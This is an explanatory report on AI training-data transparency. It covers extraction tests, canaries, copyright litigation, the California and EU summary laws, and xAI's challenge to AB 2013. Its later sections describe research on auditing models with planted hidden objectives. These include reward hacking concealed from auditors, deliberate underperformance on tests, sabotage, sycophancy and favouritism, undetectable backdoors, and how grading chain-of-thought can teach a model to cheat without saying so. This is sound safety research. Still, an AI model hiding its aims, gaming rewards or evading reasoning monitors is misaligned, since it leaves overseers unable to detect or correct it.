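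The models could produce the deleted text because near-copies had survived the deletion or because the text followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model reinventing original writing, which supports using long extracted passages as evidence that a book was in the training data.

However, they also showed that a developer could exploit the gap. They trained existing models on many damaged copies of a recent text, for example with random words replaced, and some wrote out the undamaged original. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its data contained no exact copy of a text that its model can recite.

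Extracting a long passage from a model shows that the text, or something very close to it, was in the training data, but not where it came from. The source could be a purchased e-book, a pirate library or, for a much-quoted book, hundreds of web pages.

### Planting a control in advance

Authors can get a valid comparison if they prepare it before they publish. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest planting a random string, known as a canary, which works like this:

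1. A publisher draws a nine-digit number at random and hides it in the code of a web page, where a program that collects web pages will find it but readers will not.
2. After a developer releases a model, the publisher measures how probable the model finds the planted number and the other numbers that might have been drawn.
3. The publisher ranks them. If the model never saw the page, the planted number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

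If the publisher draws from N possible numbers, the planted one has a k/N chance of ranking in the top k by luck. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so one would rank in the top 1,000 by luck one time in a million. The test needs no reference model, because the planted number is compared with the numbers the publisher did not draw. It also avoids the Leo Osborne problem, because a hidden number won't appear in reviews or fan fiction.

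The method does not work for books already in circulation. It also requires token probabilities, and a developer may strip out hidden text before training. Even if the number survives, the model may not memorise it, so a poor rank does not prove that the developer left the book out of the training data. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes several kinds of planted text and reports that in one configuration a positive result favoured the author's claim by 73 to 1. Its figures come from 36,000 simulated trials rather than tests on commercial models, so they show only what the method might achieve.

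A publisher could plant a different string in each edition of a book and perhaps learn which edition the model was trained on, but not whether the developer had paid for it.

### What discovery showed in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In August 2024, the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in a federal court in California. Their complaint cited the Pile, a public dataset that included Books3. American lawsuits then go through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath.

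Judge William Alsup described the resulting evidence in his order of 23 June 2025. An Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3 in early 2021. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis, a pirate site. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate site. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept the pirated files in a central library, even those it had decided not to use for training.

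A file that Anthropic never used for training cannot have affected Claude's answers, so neither extraction nor membership inference could have revealed it. Testing also could not have shown where the files it did use came from, since a model learns essentially the same thing from a pirated copy of a novel as from a scanned one. The writers did not allege that Claude had given infringing copies of their books to its users.

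The outcome depended on where the copies came from. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026), the court ruled that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, and so needed no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies for the central library was not. Even a writer who had extracted her whole novel from Claude would have needed Anthropic's records to show where the company got it.

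Authors could also sue together more easily over how their books were acquired than over memorisation. Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because a model may memorise one book and not the next, even by the same author. When a company downloads books from a pirate library, the legal question is the same for every book. In July 2025, Alsup allowed a class action on behalf of the copyright owners of books that Anthropic had taken from the two pirate sites.

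US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work. The September 2025 settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, so in theory Anthropic faced damages of up to $72 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. Because the case never went to trial, the public learned only what was in the court filings and the judge's orders.

### Why the OpenAI plaintiffs wanted chat logs

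The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI in New York, and their discovery disputes with the company have included access to the model's answers. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The plaintiffs can query ChatGPT but see only the answers to their own prompts. If they extract an article after thousands of attempts, OpenAI can reply that no ordinary user would do that. Cooper and colleagues agree that the case against a developer is weaker when a plaintiff's lawyer has to work that hard to extract the text. The logs can show how often ordinary users received copied text, which outsiders can't find out by testing.

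A random sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to measure even a rare event. If ChatGPT copied from the plaintiffs' work in one conversation in a million, the sample would contain about 20 cases. If it contained none, the rule of three would put the true rate below about one in 6.7 million, provided that the plaintiffs could recognise every copy. However, the lawyers would receive conversations from people who have nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds.

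But the logs cannot show how OpenAI obtained an article or a book. To find that out, the plaintiffs need the kind of records that Anthropic had to produce, and authors who are not suing anyone have no right to demand them. Kochetkov examined 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that created a general duty for a developer to acknowledge to authors that it had trained on their work.

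## Training-data summaries required in California and the EU

A California law and a European Union law now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, which authors can read without suing. These summaries can disclose properties that no test can reveal, such as whether the developer paid for its data. How much readers learn depends on how much detail the laws require and whether anyone checks what developers report.

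### California's twelve topics

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, in September 2024. It applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or audio resembling their training data. Under the law, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces, a developer must post documentation on its website. This must include a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics:

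1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. Whether they include personal information
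8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying individuals
9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificial data that statistically resembles real data

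The first summaries were due on 1 January 2026. A developer must now post one before each new release or substantial update. The law covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022 and applies to developers of any size. It exempts systems used only for security or only to fly aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

The law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary has to be, and California's Attorney General had issued no guidance by January 2026, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). Readers also learn little from some of the topics, even when the developer answers honestly. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes or draws something original, so almost any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted material. Answering yes on the fifth topic therefore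 doesn't distinguish one developer's data from another's.

### The EU's template

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. These models can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build them into their products. The requirement also covers open-source models. According to the Act's preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights.

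Providers must follow a three-part template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The first part covers general facts such as the type and approximate size of the data. The second lists sources by kind, including public datasets, data from third parties, web pages, user data and synthetic data. In the third, the provider explains how it respected copyright holders' requests not to use their work and how it removed illegal content.

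For web pages, the provider must name the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each, with a shorter list for small companies. A provider that collected text from ten million domains would have to name one million. The list would probably include a national newspaper's site but not a novelist's personal site. It also may not help the novelist find out whether her book was used, because the provider could have bought and scanned a printed copy.

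| | California, AB 2013 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Format | The developer's own, covering twelve topics | The Commission's template |
| Start of the duty | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Enforcer | None named, but probably the Attorney General | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
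| Highest penalty | $2,500 per violation, under another law | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

Under Article 101, the EU could fine a general-purpose model company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. AB 2013 contains no penalty, but Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect California to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which sets a limit of $2,500 per violation. The maximum penalty would then depend on how a court counted violations. A developer with ten undocumented models would owe at most $25,000 if each missing summary were one violation, but up to $2.5 billion if the court instead counted one for each of a million Californian users.

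### What the published summaries reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries under the California law. Sokhansanj describes them as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that OpenAI describes its systems together rather than individually and says it began collecting data around 2018.

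A novelist who reads this description learns almost nothing about whether or how a company used her book. The description would fit both a company that bought every book it used and one that took books from a pirate site, since pirate sites are publicly available too. She also can't tell which model might have used her work, or when.

The twelve topics could reveal much more if developers answered them fully. Suppose AB 2013 had applied when Anthropic was collecting books from pirate sites, and the company had trained a public model on them. To answer fully, Anthropic would have named Library Genesis under the first topic and stated under the sixth that it had neither bought nor licensed those files. Authors would have learned the central fact of *Bartz v. Anthropic* without a lawsuit. They would still not have learned about the pirated files that Anthropic stored but never used for training,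 because the law covers only data used to develop a system.

In Europe, open-source developers have published better summaries than the leading companies. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five summaries with a framework they built for the purpose. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed.

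These five came from the few developers that had published anything, so the pass rate is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. A good grade also doesn't prove that a summary is true. More importantly, in March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary from any leading developer, and they name OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, which falls far short of the template. Cost is a poor excuse, since small research teams had produced full summaries. The extra time allowed for older models doesn't explain the missing summaries well either, because the leading companies have released many models since August 2025.

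Blankvoort and colleagues suspected that the companies were taking advantage of a delay in enforcement. The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. The March findings therefore show how the companies behaved when they faced no penalty, and may no longer hold. In late October, Orr still described early compliance with both laws as broad and vague. But his main example was OpenAI's Californian summary, so his article is weak evidence of how companies have responded to the Commission's new powers.

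### Asking whether one book was used

An author could not learn from even a complete summary whether a developer used her book. Shen and colleagues call this a specification gap, meaning that the information a law requires is not enough to achieve the law's goal. They sort disclosures into levels, which the table compares with the two summary laws.

| Level | What the developer provides | Do the summary laws require it? |
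|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, contents and processing | Yes, in general terms |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | How the data was obtained, including licences, contracts and pay for data workers | In part, but not contracts or pay |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | No |
| 2b. Subset access | A sample or a part of the data | No |
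| 2c. Full access | All the data | No |

The author needs level 2a. She would submit her book, and the developer would search its training data and tell her whether the book is there. That answer would be far better evidence than she could get by querying the model, which may have been trained on her book without being able to reproduce it.

Somebody would have to decide what counts as a match. Suppose the developer scanned a printed copy and the software misread one word in 200. A 50-word passage would survive intact about 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78), but an 80,000-word novel would almost never do so, and a search for its whole text would wrongly find no match. Searching for any single passage could produce a false match, because a review might quote it. One solution would be to search for every passage and report the share found, which should be high for a copy of the book and low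 for a few reviews. This would still miss paraphrases and translations, and Shen and colleagues call for research into definitions that don't depend on matching words.

The author would also have to trust the search's answer. An auditor with access to the training data could test the search by drawing 3,000 random documents from it and submitting them as an ordinary author would. If every answer were yes, the rule of three would put the share of wrongly denied documents below about 0.1%. But the audit would cover only the data that the developer showed the auditor, so if the developer had hidden an entire dataset, both the search and the audit would miss it. Shen and colleagues consider this the harder problem, because an examiner can check whether a disclosed text was used but can hardly establish that the developer disclosed everything.

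Developers have reasonable objections to such a service. It would be expensive, and a competitor could submit millions of documents to find out what the training data contains. Limiting searches to people who can show that they own the work would make that harder. Developers would probably object more strongly to the risk of lawsuits, since every match could lead to a claim.

### Who would check, and what would change

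Shen and colleagues call the second problem the enforcement gap. AB 2013 doesn't assign any agency to check summaries. The author could sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is much harder than showing that she lost money because it copied her book. If she won, she could get only a court order or restitution, not the civil penalty. The AI Act gives individuals no explicit right to sue.

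A developer may therefore decide that breaking the disclosure law is safer than obeying it. A vague summary in California risks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, while one that names a pirate library could invite a lawsuit like the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. But California seems to intend some enforcement, since Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department requested money to monitor compliance.

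Supporters of these laws often compare the summaries to nutrition labels on food. Shen and colleagues argue that the history of those labels is a warning. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of the products it randomly sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than food, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice but can't determine from a model's answers how much of its training data was licensed.

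The last problem is the impact gap, which remains even if summaries are accurate and complete. Customers can punish a developer for its data practices only if they can switch to one with better practices. If every model that writes good news articles was trained on copyrighted journalism, customers who need such a model can't switch. Companies may also respond by disclosing too much. After sesame became a labelled allergen in the United States, more foods listed it, since a company is less likely to face a penalty for listing sesame unnecessarily than for leaving it out. An AI developer can similarly state that every dataset may contain copyrighted or personal material.

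A membership query could confirm that the author's book was in the training data, but her claim could also depend on how the developer got the book, as in *Bartz*. She would therefore need to know which dataset contained it and where that dataset came from. California's sixth topic covers licensing, but a developer that describes all its datasets together doesn't link the licensing information to a particular book. A more useful law would require developers who confirm that a work was included to name the dataset and state how they acquired it.

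### What the contents leave out

Orr raises a different objection, that a list of contents doesn't explain why the developer chose them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, and the public doesn't know how these crawlers decide which pages to collect. Orr cites research that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A summary that lists "public web pages" doesn't show these decisions. He adds that developers usually write their documentation afterwards, as a tidy story in which they seem to have had no alternatives.

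He is right that reasons can matter as much as contents. Judge Alsup's order in *Bartz* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "legal/practice/business slog" that the company wanted to avoid when it took pirated books instead of buying them. That reason came out in discovery, and even a perfect answer to all twelve of California's topics would not have included it.

But reasons are also the easiest part of a disclosure to invent. A regulator can check a claim about licences against the contracts, but a company can write a respectable explanation for almost any dataset after the fact. A duty to explain would be more useful if developers had to record their reasons when they chose the data and let an auditor read the records. Orr's objection also matters less to the author than to someone studying bias. She mainly wants to know whether the developer used her book and whether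 it paid, and neither answer depends on the developer's motives.

### xAI's case against the California law

On 29 December 2025, three days before the first summaries were due, xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing AB 2013. The company, now called SpaceXAI, claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague to obey.

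The US Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Popular AI's summary of xAI's later reply brief, the company added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

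The company's best point is that AB 2013 covers systems released up to two years and eight months before California enacted it, so some developers chose their data with no warning that they would have to describe it. Sokhansanj explains that the outcome depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect, when it developed the information, to keep it secret. AB 2013 also has no provision for redacting trade secrets, unlike SB 53, California's later law on safety practices.

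California's best reply is that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. If the Attorney General accepts a summary as general as OpenAI's, xAI can write an equally general one without revealing its secrets.

**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts apply one of three tests, and the choice often decides the case:

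- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI wants this test.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which comes from a case called *Central Hudson*, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, from a case called *Zauderer*, the state may require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product if the burden is reasonable. California and its supporters want a lenient test of this kind.

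xAI argued that California was trying to influence Grok's views by targeting its training data. The state describes the summaries as facts about a product that help customers compare systems. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, liken them to an ingredient label. Rashkovich works for an organisation that filed a brief on California's side.

### The March ruling and the appeal

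Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. Mondaq reports that he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its datasets "generalized" and "abstract". He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because the law lists what a summary must contain and xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its complaint.

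The ruling was much closer on the free-speech claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes it at length. Bernal saw no attempt to control what models output. He gave the example of a customer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether the developer trained it on certain medical data. But he chose the intermediate test over the lenient one, and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", though not a likelihood. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than it needs to.

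xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", which the judge himself had called insufficient. In xAI's view, he had ruled for the state on a guess that it might later prove something better. This is probably the company's strongest argument, because the intermediate test requires the state to justify the law. Against it, a company that wants a law suspended before trial has to show that it is likely to win, and Bernal found the evidence too thin for that.

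Some free-speech advocates sided with California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which argues for a relaxed First Amendment test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products. In this view, the summaries serve the amendment's purpose by giving people facts that only the companies have.

The three judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. That day, Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that they appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to post summaries remains in force.

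The required level of detail creates a problem for both sides. California answers the trade-secret claim by stressing that summaries can be general, but more general summaries are less helpful to the consumers whose interests justify the law. xAI argues that the summaries would be valuable to its rivals and useless to its customers. Both claims could be true, since a rival's engineers might exploit a detail that means nothing to a customer. But it is hard to see what a rival could learn from a summary like OpenAI's.

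The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, so a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a ruling for xAI based on trade secrets or vagueness might defeat AB 2013 but leave most other disclosure laws intact. A broad ruling that applied strict scrutiny to factual disclosures would also threaten the laws that make AI companies publish their safety practices.

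## Auditing a model with a planted objective

Even with a complete list of a model's training data, readers would not know what the model had learned to pursue. Training can give a model an aim that its developer did not intend or does not disclose. To test how well examiners can discover an undisclosed aim, researchers have planted one in a model and asked other people to look for it.

### Three of four teams

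*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment of this kind, called an auditing game. A red team chooses a fault and trains a model to have it. Auditors then investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. The red team can tell whether the auditors succeeded because it knows the right answer, whereas nobody can be sure what there is to find in a commercial model.

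The planted objective was reward hacking, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. A model that hacks its reward exploits the grader's mistakes instead of doing what the grader was meant to encourage. If a grader wrongly favours long answers, the model pads its answers. The red team also trained the model to conceal its objective from people who tried to get the model to reveal it.

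Four teams of researchers investigated the model, and three found the objective. This shows that an audit can work, but not how often. If the teams were a random sample of competent auditors, their results would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99% for this model. The teams also knew that the audit was an exercise, so they had good reason to keep looking when the first day's questions turned up nothing. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and may stop too early.

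The teams also couldn't repeat the test, because people who have learned the answer cannot search for it again.

### What the answers, the internals and the training data contributed

AI agents can repeat an audit with no memory of the last attempt. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes a replay of the same game with an agent in place of each human team. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which extract information from a model's internals.

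A single agent solved the game 13% of the time and often fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another program combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Some of the gain comes from having more attempts. If the runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success about 43% of the time, and ten would do so 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which of the conflicting reports was right.

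The three sources of evidence served different purposes. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to examine the model's internals and found signs that it recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed the habit by questioning the model. The training data could help explain where such habits came from. A report from one agent's run, published by Anthropic, mentions more than 630 references to fictional studies and proposes examining them further to find out how they were created.

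Anthropic concluded that interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning. A customer has no access to the model's internals or training data, and could have noticed the bottled water only by happening to ask about something to drink.

These success rates may be too high, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them. The agents are also imperfect substitutes for human auditors, because they sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not.

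### Fifty-six models instead of one

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out whether such results hold for other models and other faults. They trained versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters every user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. A third gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

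The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, the model learned from 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, which they adapted from Marks and colleagues, it learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. After this training, many models admitted the behaviour when asked directly. So the researchers collected the prompts that had led to these admissions and trained the models not to make them, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised the original admissions. With fourteen behaviours, two ways to plant them and two ways to conceal them, they produced 56 models.

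The auditor was an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, because a regulator given one correct guess and nine false ones would still have to find out which was correct.

The table shows how often the agent succeeded with ordinary chat alone and with chat plus some of the researchers' tools. "Scaffolded" means a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool and ran them all.

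| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Writes the first words of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | | 34.5% to 35.0% |
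| Petri | Supplies 50 conversations that another agent has already held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activations to push it towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, which seems to contradict the finding that internals were key. How the models were trained explains part of the difference. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on invented documents and given the milder concealment training. They hardly helped on models that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. Marks and colleagues had also used invented documents, which may be part of why interpretability did well in their game.

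Outsiders may still need audit access despite this result. Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool black-box if it doesn't read or change the model's internals, but customers of a closed model often can't use even these tools. To make a model write the user's next message, the tester has to control the hidden markers that separate speakers, and a provider can keep that control to itself. Ordinary chat, the option closest to a customer's access, revealed the behaviour in about a third of the runs. Anyone can use the better tools on an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model would have to provide them.

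AuditBench also gave the agent no way to search the training data with any of its 13 sets of tools, though such searches had been very useful in the replay. A search would probably have exposed the invented documents quickly, since there were 40,000 of them and they described the behaviour outright.

### Why a useful tool may not help

Some tools raised the agent's success rate on particular models. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. On one of them, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label. The tool showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed the bias. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which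 don't use the model's internals, each succeeded in 15 runs on the same model.

The models that favoured Anthropic researchers are the opposite case. Chat rarely exposed the favouritism, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent used scaffolded user sampling, the models produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, because their training conversations had contained such people. This led the agent to compare how the models treated staff of different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

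Often, though, a tool produced good evidence and the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues identify three reasons:

- **The agent neglected the tool.** It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.
- **The tool distracted it.** Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.
- **It could not get from the evidence to the right idea.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

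People and stronger agents may be better at this last step. Still, a law that gives auditors the model's weights does not guarantee that they will find anything, because that also depends on their skill and time.

Success depended more on the model than on the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On that kind, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a commercial model with a secret aim would resemble. It might be harder to audit than any of them. The researchers planted each behaviour in a short round of extra training, which earlier work found leaves unusually clear traces inside a model. An aim that emerged gradually over the whole of training could be more spread out.

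### When there may be nothing to find

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor misses one but not how often an auditor wrongly flags a harmless model. Two other experiments included harmless models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately did badly on tests. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each deliberately underperforming model was doing so, and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. They also had to give evidence that a referee could follow. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models. This is a problem for outside testers, who see only the low score.

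The other experiment had a better outcome. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Two harmless models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both.

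The false-alarm rate matters because most models that auditors examine will probably have no hidden objective. Suppose that one model in twenty has one, and that an audit finds 58% of these, like the best tool in AuditBench, but also flags 10% of the rest. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged models would have a hidden objective. A clean result would reduce the chance that a model has one from 5% to 2.4%. If the audit found only 22%, as on the hardest models in AuditBench, a clean result would barely reduce it, to 4.4%.

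Better tools can improve these figures, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no feasible amount of testing will find.

### Why it matters who read the reasoning

A model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) may give an auditor a shortcut, because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a second AI model can catch far more misconduct by reading this text than by watching only the first model's actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls such monitoring a new and fragile opportunity.

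A developer can lose the opportunity to detect cheating from a model's reasoning by grading that reasoning during training. Suppose that a model cannot repair a program and writes, "I'll change the test so that it always passes." If the grader lowers the score because of this sentence, the model can avoid the penalty in future either by not cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence. Training rewards both equally. The developer may then see no sign of cheating in the reasoning and conclude that it has fixed the fault, even though the model still cheats.

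If the grader sees only the final result, the model gains little by leaving the sentence out of its reasoning. Readers therefore can't judge how far to trust clean reasoning unless they know whether the developer graded it.

A model's answers don't reveal whether training put pressure on its reasoning. Two models may both leave cheating out of their reasoning, one because it doesn't consider cheating and the other because grading taught it not to mention it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) scores 21 facts that developers could disclose about their models' reasoning, on scales from 1 to 5. Training pressure on the reasoning received 5 for how much it would inform readers and 1 for whether outsiders could verify it. The paper leaves it out of its recommended disclosures, partly because it is so hard to verify and partly because developers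 regard details of training as commercial secrets.

### What the developers have admitted

The companies have reported several lapses. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, lists three at Anthropic.

- **Claude Opus 4.** Training exposed the model's reasoning to grading, apparently because staff had not settled whether they wanted to avoid this. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with clearing the matter up.
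- **Claude Opus 4.6.** According to the system card, a technical error exposed the reasoning in a small number of training episodes. The share was below 0.01%, but most of them came near the end of training, where they may have had more influence.
- **Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.** A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes. Anthropic did not notice it for a long time, and disclosed it in an update to its risk report on Mythos.

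Redwood thanked Anthropic for reporting the errors and noted that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training.

OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of grading, ran it on past training, and found that some graders had seen the reasoning of recent models. It had used the affected grader on 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Redwood's staff, who follow this subject closely and talk to people at the company, had believed that graders hadn't seen the reasoning, and OpenAI presumably had too.

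In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, but this is a different problem. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and is better at controlling what it writes. None of this shows that OpenAI graded Astra's reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that the model has a new design that lets it do more of its thinking internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Google DeepMind also reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible and informative.

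These disclosures describe the effect, but outsiders also need to know the cause. If a new design is responsible, the reasoning may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. If grading is responsible, it could have removed exactly the passages that a monitor looks for.

### How one outside review went

OpenAI investigated whether accidentally grading its models' reasoning during RL had done any harm, and showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publishing them. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* sets out the two main arguments. Graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not, and OpenAI's usual measure of how well a monitor can read a model stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found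 no change in that measure.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, and wrote that the evidence had removed about 80% of the concern the lapse had caused him. He illustrated the rest with a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader lowered its score only then. The grader's average scores and the usual measure would hardly change, but over a long enough training run, the model might learn never to mention the subject. He put the chance of something like this at around 3%.

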